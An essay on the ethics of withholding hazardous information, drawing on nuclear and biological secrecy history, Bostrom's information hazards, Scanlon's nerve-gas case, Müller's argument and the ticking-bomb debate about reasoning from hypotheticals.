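# When Withholding Hazardous Information Is Justified, Given Uncertain and Disputed Probabilities of Misuse

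## Hazardous information, restrictions and what a justification must show

Hazardous information is true information that could materially help someone cause serious harm to other people. Examples include a working design for a nuclear weapon and the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. Governments, scientific journals, publishers and researchers have withheld such information, delayed its release, or released it with parts missing. Physicists argued over this practice in 1939, before any country had an atomic bomb, and biologists still argue over it now. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar decision about what to withhold whenever a user asks a dangerous question.

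Withholding hazardous information is easiest to justify in thought experiments, where we can stipulate, or simply declare, that the person hearing a recipe for nerve gas intends to use it. An editor with a real manuscript has only disputed estimates of the risk of misuse, some of them from people who want a particular answer. Whether she should refuse to publish depends on several easily confused claims about the harm, the people who might read the paper, and her own standing to decide.

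### What makes information hazardous

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition is deliberately broad, and his examples include a plot summary that spoils a film, a job applicant who knows more than a rival, and a person who was safe from blackmail until she learned what the blackmailer had on her.

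Hazardous information, as defined here, is a narrower class. The harm must be serious, it must fall on others, and somebody must use the information to cause it. A spoiler meets none of these conditions. The word "materially" also excludes a school chemistry textbook, which presumably gives bomb-makers only a little help. False information can kill people too, but both definitions exclude it because the usual remedy for it is correction, which is no remedy for a weapon design that works.

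Bostrom sorted information hazards partly by the form in which the information passes between people. Three of these forms matter most for decisions about publishing.

In a data hazard, the danger lies in specific details. In a harmless example from November 2014, the Washington Post published a photograph of the master keys that US security screeners use to open approved suitcase locks. People already knew that master keys existed, but the photograph showed their exact shape. Consumerist's *Leaked Photo Leads To 3-D Printed Copies Of TSA’s Master Keys* (2015) recounts that the newspaper withdrew the picture the following August, too late to stop a security researcher from producing files for printing all seven keys. One owner of a 3-D printer made a key in five minutes, and it opened a lock on the first try.

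An idea hazard needs no such detail, because a general idea is enough to guide a capable person. In 1946 nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the atomic bomb, wrote a book explaining how it worked, using only published sources and their own reasoning. In *A tale of openness and secrecy*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) describes how one short passage alarmed the officials of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that had built the bomb. The passage mentioned, in simplified form, implosion, the principle behind the weapon dropped on Nagasaki. Even the word "implosion" was taboo inside the programme, and the War Department preferred to let potential enemies discover the idea themselves.

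Drawing attention to information can be hazardous even if the information is already in every library. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm, and a public warning about an especially potent one can shorten the search. A computer bought in Kabul after the fall of the Taliban held an April 1999 message about biological and chemical weapons from Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior figure in al-Qaeda. He wrote that his group had noticed these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by saying repeatedly how easy they were to make. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program*, René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna suggest he may have been thinking of a 1997 television appearance in which the US Secretary of Defense held up a bag of sugar to show how little anthrax would kill half of Washington. The evidence is thin, and a former director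 of the CIA traced the group's interest instead to a Japanese cult's nerve gas attack in 1995. Still, al-Zawahiri's message is about as direct a record of an attention hazard as anyone could expect to find.

These differences affect what a censor can do. An editor can cut a table of measurements from a paper and leave the argument intact, but an idea is harder to remove because a single word may be enough to convey it. When the danger lies in drawing attention to information, suppression can make things worse. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

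### Accidents and materials

Deliberate misuse is often confused with accidents, such as when a laboratory lets a dangerous virus escape by mistake, but the two call for different remedies. Better training and safer buildings can reduce escapes. Not publishing does nothing about a virus already in the freezer, although it may prevent accidents elsewhere by keeping other laboratories from repeating the work. The misuse probability is the chance that someone deliberately uses the information to cause the harm in question over a stated period, so it excludes accidents.

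Much of the existing law on dangerous biology controls materials and equipment rather than knowledge. The main US programme for dangerous agents and toxins covers only their possession, use and transfer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). A separate federal framework, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, sets out how to screen purchases of synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it.

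Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme shows why the difference matters. Its leaders had read books and articles from leading scientific journals, and they recruited a trained microbiologist, but he failed to get a disease-causing strain and complained about money. The same Japanese cult had ample funds, yet it too ended up with only a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. Information was far from sufficient in these cases, but the boundary between information and materials is less firm than it was, because a synthesis machine can turn a genetic sequence into physical DNA. Bostrom pointed out in 2011 that the genomes of several extremely dangerous viruses were already public and that DNA synthesis was getting better and easier to obtain.

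### Who restricts, and how

A restriction is any deliberate limit on who gets information. Most forms of restriction appear in the early history of nuclear physics, each imposed by a different party.

On 2 February 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to his French colleague Frédéric Joliot about the possibility of a chain reaction in uranium. In his recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if the reaction looked feasible. That spring leading American and British physicists agreed to withhold publication, but Joliot refused. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, Smyth writes that Joliot apparently refused because one letter had gone to an American journal before everyone in America had joined the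 agreement. Physicists continued to publish freely for about another year, apart from a few papers that their authors withheld.

In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in all American scientific journals. The *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, received two letters in January and March 1941 that reported the discovery of plutonium, and held them back until April 1946. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) reproduces the correspondence that preceded their release. Delay like this is probably the mildest form of restriction, because the physicists eventually got credit and the public eventually learned the physics. The delay still had drawbacks. Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, told the editor that waiting any longer "would do actual harm" by holding up research.

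The Pennsylvania physicists first met resistance through their publisher, McGraw-Hill, which sent the manuscript to two outside readers. The readers warned that the government would probably regard parts of it as classified. The physicists denounced scientific censorship at a press conference, then agreed to let the War Department review the manuscript. Wellerstein explains that redaction, the removal of particular passages, was difficult because officials could not tell the physicists exactly which sentences to cut without confirming that those sentences were right. The army eventually offered a letter of approval if the whole section on bomb design was removed, and a letter of objection to the publisher if it stayed. The physicists agreed to remove the section.

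No statute clearly forbade their book when they wrote it, but that same year Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons unless the government had expressly declassified them. The maximum penalty was death. It was unclear whether "all data" included what private citizens had worked out for themselves, but some readers of the law at the time thought it did.

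Some restrictions are less strict than a ban. Under managed access, vetted people receive the information on conditions, while the general public does not. An AI company can also make its system refuse certain questions, which prevents people from getting the answers from that system but not from any other source.

States can also act earlier, by preventing the information from being produced. In July 2026 the US government adopted the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced its 2024 rules on dual-use research, meaning legitimate research whose results could also be used to do harm. The new policy ends federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter an infectious agent or toxin so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Preventing research eliminates the risk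 that its results will leak, but also any chance of using them to make a vaccine.

### The presumption in favour of openness

In all these episodes, somebody had to explain why information should be withheld. Hardly anyone asks a scientist to justify publishing an ordinary result. Bostrom observed that almost nobody favours ignorance as a general policy, and that the accepted cases for it, such as keeping juries impartial or patients anonymous, are exceptions. Several reasons support this presumption in favour of disclosure, and some apply more strongly to technical secrets than others.

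Former Manhattan Project researchers were the first in the nuclear age to press the scientific reason for openness, when they lobbied Congress in 1945 and 1946. They argued that science needs open communication, and that secrecy would gain a little time against a rival but do serious harm to American research. Publication also exposes mistakes, because few people can read a secret result and its critics are not among them. John Stuart Mill made the general argument in 1859 that, because people are fallible, open discussion is a better way to find the truth than letting an authority suppress what it believes is false.

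Defence is a reason for openness as well as for secrecy. When the US government announced its 2026 policy, the American Society for Microbiology objected that shutting down several broad categories of research would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that it would be better to pay for facilities and training that make the work safe. The society represents people whose work is at stake, so its claim should be checked but not dismissed for that reason. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz went further and held that, at least in peacetime, a country that keeps fewer secrets ends up militarily stronger.

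Secrecy can also weaken self-government, because citizens cannot judge a policy on weapons they know nothing about. The US government released Smyth's report in August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki, but left out much of what it considered sensitive. The Nuclear Museum describes the report as an attempt to balance secrecy against a democratic responsibility.

The remaining reasons concern rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* surveys arguments that speakers have an interest in saying what they think, and that listeners have an interest in hearing it and making up their own minds. A state treats readers like children when it bans a book because they might believe it. This argument is strongest for opinions. It applies less easily to instructions, because a recipe does not persuade anyone, and the usual liberal remedy of answering harmful speech with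 more speech does not work against accurate directions. The encyclopedia lists telling a murderer where his victim is among the communications that a state may uncontroversially restrict, and that is true information that helps someone do harm. The scientific and defensive reasons apply as strongly to technical facts as to opinions, and in most disputes over hazardous research they probably matter more than the reasons based on rights.

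Bostrom also argued that norms of truthful reporting are valuable and fragile, and that convenient exceptions could erode them. He thought this might be the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness, and noted that the argument itself appeals to an information hazard.

### The argument for restriction

The presumption here can be overcome, but it puts the burden of proof on the side that wants to restrict information, so that side loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. The Supreme Court of Canada set out what would meet such a burden in a 1986 judgment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes as representative. A measure limiting a basic right must be rationally connected to its aim, impair the right as little as possible, and have effects in proportion to the importance of the aim.

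For hazardous information, those requirements depend on claims about what people would do with it. The argument that a given party may restrict a given piece of information has five premises, all of which are necessary.

1. **The harm would be grave.** A critic refutes this by showing that even a successful misuse would do limited damage, as with the luggage keys.
2. **Misuse is likely enough.** This fails if the people who would want to cause the harm are too few, too unskilled or too poorly equipped for the risk to reach the level that its gravity calls for.
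3. **Withholding would lower that likelihood.** To refute it, one would have to show that the same people would find the information elsewhere, work it out for themselves, or fail just as often with it as without it.
4. **The harm prevented outweighs what is lost.** It is enough to show that the losses to science, defence and public debate are larger than the expected harm avoided (roughly, the size of the harm times the reduction in its probability), or that a milder restriction would give the same protection for less.
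5. **The restricting party is entitled and competent to judge.** The refutation here is either that the party has no authority over the information or that its judgement on such questions is unreliable.

People most easily confuse premises 2 and 3. Suppose a group has a one in ten chance of carrying out an attack whether or not a paper appears. Misuse is then alarmingly likely, but withholding the paper does not make it less likely. Premise 3 depends on the counterfactual impact, which is the probability of the harm if the information is released minus its probability if the information is restricted. In this example it is zero. If the chance without the paper were one in twenty, the counterfactual impact would be five percentage points, and premise 4 would depend on how much it is worth to reduce the risk by that amount.

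Premise 5 differs from the others because the first four could all be true without settling whose decision it is. Norris Bradbury, who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1946, reviewed the Pennsylvania manuscript and was disturbed by its chapter on bomb design. He still urged the War Department to say only that the book involved none of the project's work.

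## Imagined cases in which withholding is plainly right

Three philosophers have imagined discoveries so dangerous that few readers would want the discoverer to publish them: a home-made nerve gas, a nuclear bomb that anyone could build, and a way to kill all life on Earth. They give different reasons for withholding, and some of those reasons would also justify restricting much real information.

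### The nerve gas recipe

In 1972 the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon published "A Theory of Freedom of Expression", a defence of free speech meant to hold even where speech leads to serious harm. The defence would be absurd if it protected an inventor who discovered how anyone could make nerve gas from household materials and wanted to publish the recipe. Scanlon thought that the state could stop the inventor, but that it could not ban political propaganda or a theological tract merely because it would persuade people to do harm, even if the harm was as great. He therefore needed a difference between the recipe and the tract other than the amount of harm.

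Scanlon found the difference in how each one leads to harm. Some expression moves people to act by pointing out what they take to be good reasons. Other expression works differently, for instance by "providing them with the means to do what they wanted to do anyway", as quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"*. A reader of the tract decides to kill because he accepts its reasons, so his own judgement comes between the author and the victim. A reader of the recipe may have decided to kill long ago and lacked only the means, which the recipe gives him.

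Scanlon thought ordinary ideas about legal responsibility support this distinction. An adviser who argues for robbing a bank seems less responsible for the robbery than someone who hands over the combination to the safe. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes question whether we think the adviser is less responsible than the driver of the getaway car. An adviser who talked a reluctant friend into the robbery may well be more to blame than the driver, so the distinction probably cannot rest on blame alone.

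His main argument was that a government's legitimate powers are those that citizens could accept while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. Such citizens can accept laws that they have to obey, because a person can obey a law and still think it wrong. But they cannot let the government decide what they believe or which reasons they find convincing. If it could suppress a tract because the tract might convince them, they would be relying on the government's judgement instead of their own.

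From this Scanlon derived what he called the Millian Principle, after John Stuart Mill. Under the principle, a government may not justify a legal restriction on expression by citing either of two harms:

- (a) people would come to hold false beliefs as a result of the expression;
- (b) people would do harm because the expression led them to think a harmful act worth performing, and this is the only link between the expression and the harm.

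The recipe falls outside clause (b) because it does not meet the clause's last condition. A government that bans the recipe is worried that readers will be able to make the gas, whatever their opinions. The ban also takes away nothing that the argument about authority protects, since a citizen without the recipe can still read every argument for or against killing. Scanlon did not claim that people have a right to all the information that might help them decide something. Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, quotes him as saying that it is "a long step" from his limit on government authority to such a right.

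Godfrey-Smith finds it notable that Scanlon needed some "footwork" to deal with the nerve gas. But Scanlon's distinction between giving people reasons to act and giving them the means reflects a real difference, and is not just wording chosen to avoid an embarrassing result. A tract can cause a massacre even if every sentence in it is false, whereas a recipe for nerve gas has to be correct to work. Hazardous information is true by definition, so most of it provides means, which Scanlon left open to restriction.

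### Warnings that also instruct

The distinction is less clear when the same words supply both reasons and means. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes give the example of telling a would-be robber that a certain bank has lax security, which gives her both a reason to choose that bank and some knowledge of how to rob it. Even the nerve gas recipe supplies both to some readers. A man who had dismissed poisoning as too difficult might decide it was worth doing once he learned how easy it was. The notes raise the question of why clause (b) does not then protect the recipe. Presumably it is unprotected because his new belief is not the only link to the harm, as he still needs the method to act on it.

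A warning is harder to classify. Suppose the inventor is public-spirited and wants the legislature to restrict the sale of a household product, but nobody will believe her unless she shows how the gas is made. The recipe is evidence that gives legislators a reason to change the law, but it also gives poisoners a means to kill. Scanlon's distinction classifies a publication's effects on particular readers, and this publication has both kinds of effect.

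The Millian Principle can handle this up to a point, because it limits the justifications a government may give instead of sorting speech into protected and unprotected kinds. The government may not suppress the warning on the ground that it would turn voters against the product. It may cite the danger of the gas, which makes a ban permissible in principle but not necessarily right. Within the principle's limits, Scanlon's theory still required weighing the value of the expression against other social goods, and checking that a restriction was compatible with fair access to the means of expression and with political rights. The government would therefore still have to judge how much the warning is worth, which it cannot determine just from knowing that the recipe is a means.

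The inventor could often avoid the problem by naming the product publicly and showing the method only to a few officials. This would fail if just knowing that household materials are enough could guide a competent chemist, much as the word "implosion" might have guided a physicist in 1946.

Some real publications are mixed in the same way. In the late 1970s, the magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the US Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that letting a few designated experts declare topics off-limits helped the nuclear establishment carry on as usual. Printing the secrets was part of his protest against secrecy, so an editor could not have removed them without weakening the protest.

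Scanlon's principle also gives an odd result for hazards of attention. The public warnings that caught Ayman al-Zawahiri's attention gave him no method. Any harm they did came from making him think biological and chemical weapons were worth pursuing. Under clause (b), a government may not cite that kind of harm to justify restricting speech. Officials could still choose to keep quiet, but the state could not silence a private citizen for issuing the same warning.

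### Scanlon's later doubts

Scanlon abandoned much of his theory within a decade. In a 1978 article he pointed out that the Millian Principle was hard to reconcile with laws against deceptive advertising, which exist to prevent false beliefs, or with the ban on advertising cigarettes on television. He also asked why a society should bear "unlimited costs" for free expression when the harms are of the kinds the principle lists.

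In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, Scanlon (2011) said his early theory had mistakenly relied on an "implausibly broad" appeal to autonomy. He still held that governments may not restrict political speech to prevent citizens from forming false beliefs about important political questions, but he now argued that a government with this power would clearly threaten people's important interest in making up their own minds about politics. In *Comment on Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech*, Scanlon (2011) based freedom of expression on the various reasons people have as speakers, audiences and bystanders. How much these reasons weigh depends on the subject and on evidence about what governments are likely to do with the power to regulate it.

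These doubts do not strengthen the inventor's case, because they all concern whether Scanlon gave too much protection to persuasion, and the recipe never had that protection. On his later view, bystanders who might breathe the gas have an obvious reason to want the recipe suppressed, and it is hard to think of a comparable reason for anyone to want it published. The tract is less secure than before, because its protection now depends partly on a judgement about what people lose when governments can ban tracts. A sufficiently destructive tract could in principle lose that protection.

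Godfrey-Smith defends a version of the 1972 view that keeps the special status of making up one's mind but drops the Kantian theory of agency behind it. He concedes that without the theory it is hard to refuse to balance free expression against other things, since open discussion is valuable largely as a means to forming beliefs. He still resists balancing case by case, partly because he has little trust in the people who would do it.

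### Easy nukes

In the nerve gas case, everyone assumes that stopping the inventor would keep the recipe secret. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagined a more destructive discovery without making that assumption.

A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagined that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. The real Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. In Bostrom's story, Szilard also realises how easy it would be to set off an explosion, and sees that he must keep this secret no matter what.

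Szilard would first have to persuade other physicists to stop publishing. Few will agree unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Suppose he convinces the US government to ban nuclear physics outside its own secure facilities. Universities close their physics departments without being able to explain the reason in any detail. The physicists who lose their jobs wonder what the danger is, and some work it out. One shares it with a colleague to impress him. Someone who opposes the ban publishes the secret to show that the ban is useless. Spies and careless employees leak it, and scientists abroad discover it for themselves.

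The government could then try to remove the materials. It could not ban metal, so it would have to confiscate glass and batteries, put communities under strict surveillance and punish possession severely. In this scenario, which Bostrom called optimistic, he still expected many cities to be destroyed.

Bostrom assumed only that people vary, and that a small fraction of them, whom he called the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. The expected number of these people with access to the weapon is the number of people who could build it multiplied by the fraction who would want to use it this way. Bostrom thought it plausible that this fraction is more than one in a million. If all of the world's roughly eight billion people could build the bomb, one in a million would be about 8,000 people willing to destroy civilisation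 with it. Real nuclear weapons, by contrast, are so hard to make that only nine states have them.

He then varied how hard the weapon is to make. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb with a fairly low yield. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, he expected civilisation to end within a few years. Information that only a few people can use may therefore be as dangerous as information that everyone can use, if a single success is destructive enough.

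Szilard would be right to keep quiet, although his silence would achieve less than he hoped. It might make a very large difference over the first year, because nobody else yet has the idea, but almost none over fifty years, because somebody else would almost certainly have found it. Bostrom regarded censorship as "at best a stopgap", but he also thought that gaining a little time can help if people use it to build defences. In this case there may be no defence to build, but ten more years of the cities' survival would still justify a physicist's silence, which is a small sacrifice for him. It is much less obvious that the same ten years would justify the government closing every physics department.

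The story illustrates Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which is roughly that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless policing or global governance became far stronger than they are now. He regarded the hypothesis as an open question.

### A discovery that nobody should ever use

Müller (2006), in *Some Information Is Too Dangerous to Be on the Internet*, gave the most direct argument for withholding. He began from the restrictions that most legal systems already accept. Laws on privacy, libel and copyright generally protect particular people, and those people can consent to the spread of the information. A method of mass killing does not belong to anyone in that way, so nobody can make its publication acceptable by giving permission. Müller wanted a separate category for it, and he argued in four steps:

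1. There could be information that it would always be wrong to use. If you found a way to kill all life on Earth at a stroke, using it would be wrong whatever you were trying to achieve.
2. We therefore want to prevent its use.
3. There is no further reason to want the information to spread, apart from the general principle that information should be free, and that principle is the very thing in dispute.
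4. Spreading the information is therefore wrong, and it is wrong for everyone.

He admitted that he had no argument to offer anyone who values freedom of information above whatever its use might destroy.

The argument needs the further assumption that spreading the information would make its use more likely. Telling one trustworthy colleague might not do so, and publication would not if the method needed a machine that nobody could build. Müller himself observed that nuclear proliferation had stayed low because materials and equipment were hard to get, not because information was lacking.

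The argument has a more serious problem if the information also has a defensive use. Suppose that engineers could block the method of killing all life with a simple countermeasure, but only if they understood how the method works. Killing everyone would still always be wrong, but the engineers would be using the information well. The first step is therefore true only if "use" means carrying out the killing, and the third step is false because the countermeasure gives some people a reason to know the method. If someone else is likely to make the same discovery, telling nobody could be the most dangerous choice.

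Müller conceded much of this when he turned to real weapons. He wrote that bombs and poisons can have good uses, and that if poison had been the only way to remove Hitler from power, there might have been an obligation to use it. Society also needs doctors who understand poisons and technicians who understand bombs. He concluded that a few experts should have such knowledge and that others should control how they use it, which amounts to managed access.

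One of his real examples was a set of instructions for sabotaging railway lines, published in an outlawed German periodical. In 2002 the German national railway persuaded three search engines to remove their links to the instructions. Two internet providers refused similar requests, so the railway sued them in the Netherlands and won both cases. A railway's own engineers presumably have to know what would damage a track, so at least some people should have this information.

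Information that is always wrong to use may therefore exist only in imagined cases. For real bombs and poisons, Müller relied on the claim that good uses are rare and bad ones are serious, which is a judgement about how much harm to expect and how much benefit to give up.

He drew almost the same line as Scanlon between instructions and opinions. He wrote that Al-Qaeda should be free to defend its views on a website but not to publish guidelines for making bombs. But his reason was different. He opposed censoring supposedly corrupting ideas as long as we cannot be certain that they will do harm. If he applied that standard to instructions too, he would have to permit most of them, since nobody can be certain that a particular bomb manual will hurt anyone.

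### An absolute right to publish

An absolute right to publish true information would have to hold whatever the facts were, so a single conceivable exception refutes it. The glass-and-batteries example therefore counts even though those materials cannot really destroy a city, and Scanlon's recipe is enough by itself. Anyone who would still let the inventor publish must value his freedom to do so above the lives of the people who would be gassed.

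A defender of openness can give up the absolute right and keep most of what it protected by arguing that exceptions are acceptable in principle, but that real governments would abuse the power to make them. Godfrey-Smith reports a related argument by the philosopher Joshua Cohen, who thought that balancing should tend to preserve strong protections for speech once it takes account of some lasting facts about society. One is that powerful people dislike criticism and are tempted to use whatever means they have to avoid it. An imagined case with an honest censor cannot refute a claim about actual censors. The same difficulty arises in the debate over whether police may torture someone who has hidden a ticking bomb.

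The three cases also differ in what their authors declared and what they left unsaid.

| | Scanlon's nerve gas | Bostrom's easy nukes | Müller's way to kill all life |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can use the information** | Anyone, with household materials | At first a gifted physicist, later almost anyone | Whoever finds or learns it |
| **Whether they will** | Assumed: some readers already want to kill | Almost certain, because so many people could | Not stated |
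| **Prior availability** | None; the inventor has just discovered it | None at first, but others soon rediscover it | None; it is a new discovery |
| **Legitimate uses** | None mentioned | None for the bomb, many for the physics behind it | None, by assumption |
| **Whether suppression works** | Assumed | No; it gains time at best | Assumed |
| **Honesty of the judge** | Taken for granted | Szilard is sincere and correct, but outsiders cannot check | Taken for granted |

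Changing one detail of a case can reverse the verdict. For example, if every public library already had the nerve gas recipe, stopping the inventor from sharing it would save nobody.

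## Whether verdicts on imagined cases carry over to real ones

Suppose an editor rejects a worrying manuscript because it would be right to suppress Scanlon's nerve gas recipe. The manuscript differs from the recipe in several ways, and she needs some reason to think that those differences do not matter. Philosophers have debated this kind of inference mostly in connection with torture, where the imagined case is a bomb about to go off.

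### The ticking bomb

In 1973 the political philosopher Michael Walzer described a leader who must decide whether to torture a captured rebel. The rebel "knows or probably knows" the location of several bombs that will go off in apartment buildings around the city within a day. In *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan recounts how later writers made the case less realistic by replacing the bombs with a single nuclear bomb and the rebel with a terrorist, and by removing the doubt about what he knew. In Henry Shue's 1978 version, a fanatic who would rather die than talk has put a nuclear device in the heart of Paris, and there is no time to evacuate anyone.

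According to McMahan, most people accept torture in such a case. The dispute is mainly about what follows, particularly whether governments should ever be allowed to torture.

Shue wrote one of the best-known versions of the ticking-bomb case but still thought it was the wrong thing to discuss. Lawyers say that hard cases make bad law, and he suggested that philosophers might add that "artificial cases make bad ethics". Luban (2008), in *Unthinking the Ticking Bomb*, distinguished four readings of this remark. He found most compelling the reading that some acts ought to stay unthinkable and that weakening this barrier is dangerous. On this reading, the ticking bomb turns a moral choice into a puzzle, and anyone who tries to solve it has already started to treat torture as an option.

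This reading gives little reason to object to withholding information, because keeping a secret is not unthinkable and most people do it often. The closest parallel is probably Bostrom's worry that convenient exceptions could weaken the norm of truthful reporting.

Luban's complaint about improbability applies more widely. Torture could be justified only if the interrogators knew that there is a bomb, that they have the right man, that he knows where it is, that he will talk under torture but not otherwise, that he cannot mislead them until it is too late, and that evacuation would not work. If they are 80 per cent sure of each, and the six are independent, the chance that all are true is only about one in four. Luban also examined three supposed real-life examples and concluded that they were disputed at best and urban legends at worst.

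The story leaves out other drawbacks entirely. Klampfer (2018) pointed out in *Moral Thought-Experiments, Intuitions, and Heuristics* that an interrogator needs training to make a man talk without killing him. A government that wants torture available in an emergency must therefore set up an institution for it beforehand. Klampfer also denied that approving of torture in the story gives anyone even a weak reason to legalise it.

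### What a hypothetical can establish

Defenders of the ticking-bomb thought experiment mostly admit that it is unrealistic. *Why Talk about Ticking Time-Bombs?*, a post on the University of Oxford's Uehiro ethics blog, grants that real interrogators are unlikely to be certain of the facts the case assumes, and that real torture may spread. But it argues that "the real world doesn't work that way" doesn't answer the puzzle, which is whether torture would be permissible in the case as described. Anyone who wants to draw a practical lesson has to either find a real situation in which the assumed facts hold, or admit that the real situation is different and explain how the judgement about the imagined case still supports a judgement about it.

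McMahan defended the use of imagined cases. He argued that real examples come with historical associations and irrelevant details that distort our reactions. To test whether a single factor matters, we can invent two cases that differ only in that factor and compare our judgements of them. He also thought that uncertainty matters less than critics suppose. Someone who kills an apparent attacker may also be mistaken about him, yet few people conclude that killing in self-defence is never justified. Torture usually involves far more uncertainty, but McMahan considered this a difference of degree.

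Klampfer distrusts judgements about such cases because people make them quickly and change them when the wording of a story or the order of two stories changes. He cites evidence that professional philosophers are susceptible too. Yet he regards the ticking bomb as less troublesome than most thought experiments, because people usually use it as a counterexample to the claim that torture is never permissible, and a counterexample does not have to generalise. The nerve gas recipe can likewise be a counterexample to an absolute right to publish, but the editor wants more from it than a counterexample.

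McMahan, one of the most determined defenders of the ticking bomb example, agrees with its critics about policy and did not think the example could support a law. He wanted the law to prohibit involuntary torture without exception, because torturers have almost always used it on innocent people for unjust ends, and deterring them matters more than allowing the rare justified case.

### How far withholding resembles torture

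The nerve gas case omits the same things as the ticking bomb case. Everyone in it is certain of the facts, and an official makes one decision about one recipe, with no censorship office left in place afterward. Real restriction usually needs people to read manuscripts, keep lists of forbidden subjects and punish those who disobey, and these people tend to stay in their posts after the emergency ends. When Congress acted on atomic secrets in 1946, it created a standing legal category of restricted data that applied to far more than a single book.

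But torture does a grave wrong to a particular person. An author who cannot publish suffers much less. She may be frustrated and may lose credit for a discovery, and most of the people who would have read her paper never notice its absence. Her loss can also be partly repaired. The *Physical Review* printed the plutonium letters five years late, but nobody can make a poisoner forget a recipe. The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2005) similarly pointed out in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* that someone who learns how to make a bomb gains that knowledge immediately and permanently.

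Withholding may therefore require less evidence than torture does. It would be deeply wrong to torture a man on a one-in-ten suspicion that he had planted a bomb, but an editor might be acting sensibly if she held a paper back for three months on a one-in-ten suspicion that it would help a bomber. However, if the paper would have led to a treatment, some patients may die in those three months, and releasing it later would not help them. People also cannot easily ask for the release of information they do not know exists.

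Another limit of the comparison concerns who is harmed. McMahan thought that torture in the ticking bomb case was justified mainly because the terrorist had made himself liable to it by his wrongdoing, and that we overlook this because thousands of lives are at stake. He imagined a variant in which the terrorist has ordered his subordinates to torture one innocent person at a secret location, and only torture will make him reveal where. McMahan thought it could still be permissible to torture him, even if he would suffer more than his victim. If so, the justification does not depend on preventing a much larger harm.

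A censor has no comparable argument, because neither a paper's author nor the microbiologist kept from reading it has done anything to forfeit the right to share or read it. The case for restriction must therefore rest on how much harm it prevents and how much it causes. That case may require less certainty than the case for torture, but it depends more on estimates.

### Taking the nerve gas case apart

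Changing the nerve gas case one assumption at a time meets the Oxford post's challenge, as far as it can be met at all. In the original case the recipe works, anyone can follow it, some readers want to kill, nobody else has it, it has no lawful use, a ban would keep it secret, and the official who imposes the ban is honest.

The ban still seems plainly right if nobody has tested the recipe and chemists give it an even chance of working. It still seems right if the official also knows of no particular reader who wants to poison people, and knows only that a recipe with enough readers might reach one. Even if the method also needs a trained chemist and several weeks of work, so that there is perhaps one chance in a thousand that anyone will ever die of it, this does not seem to help the inventor. The public would be accepting a small risk of murder in return for almost nothing except his satisfaction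 and some readers' curiosity.

The verdict in the nerve gas case has held up despite a great deal of doubt, which is surprising when compared with the ticking bomb case. Each new doubt about the ticking bomb weakens the case for torture, because a man will certainly suffer if the interrogators go ahead. The nerve gas case is different because hardly anyone suffers if the official is wrong.

Suppose the recipe also has a lawful use, because people sometimes make the gas by accident when they mix two products kept under the sink. Doctors who knew the recipe could recognise the symptoms, parents could store the products separately, and voters could press the manufacturer to change one of them. Publication would then save some lives but might lead to other deaths, so the verdict is no longer obvious. The official has to ask whether poisoners would kill more people than the knowledge would save,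 and doubts that did not affect the earlier verdict now matter. A chance of one in a thousand was enough to justify a ban that did no harm, but it may well be too small to justify one that leaves doctors ignorant.

The official might try to avoid the choice by telling only the manufacturer and the poison centres. That could work if the people who need the recipe are few and easy to identify. It works less well for parents, who need at least a warning not to mix the two products, because a poisoner can learn from that warning which products to mix.

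The two remaining changes further weaken the case for a ban. If a second inventor is close to the same discovery, a ban keeps the method from the poisoners for only a few months, and during those months it harms the doctors as much as before. In the other change, the official gets all his figures from the manufacturer, which would rather not redesign its product. The official's honesty made no difference while Scanlon could stipulate the facts, but it matters a great deal who estimates them, and what they want, once somebody has to.

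If every library had the recipe and it had no lawful use, a ban would be pointless but nearly harmless. If the recipe also helped doctors, the same pointless ban would lead to deaths. The original verdict is therefore easy mainly because the recipe is assumed to have no lawful use, which is the assumption least likely to hold in real cases. Volokh argued that most information that helps criminals also has valuable uses, some of which are not obvious at first. Knowing how people commit crimes helps others see which security holes to close and which laws to change. The editor's manuscript almost certainly has valuable uses too, since someone submitted it to a scientific journal.

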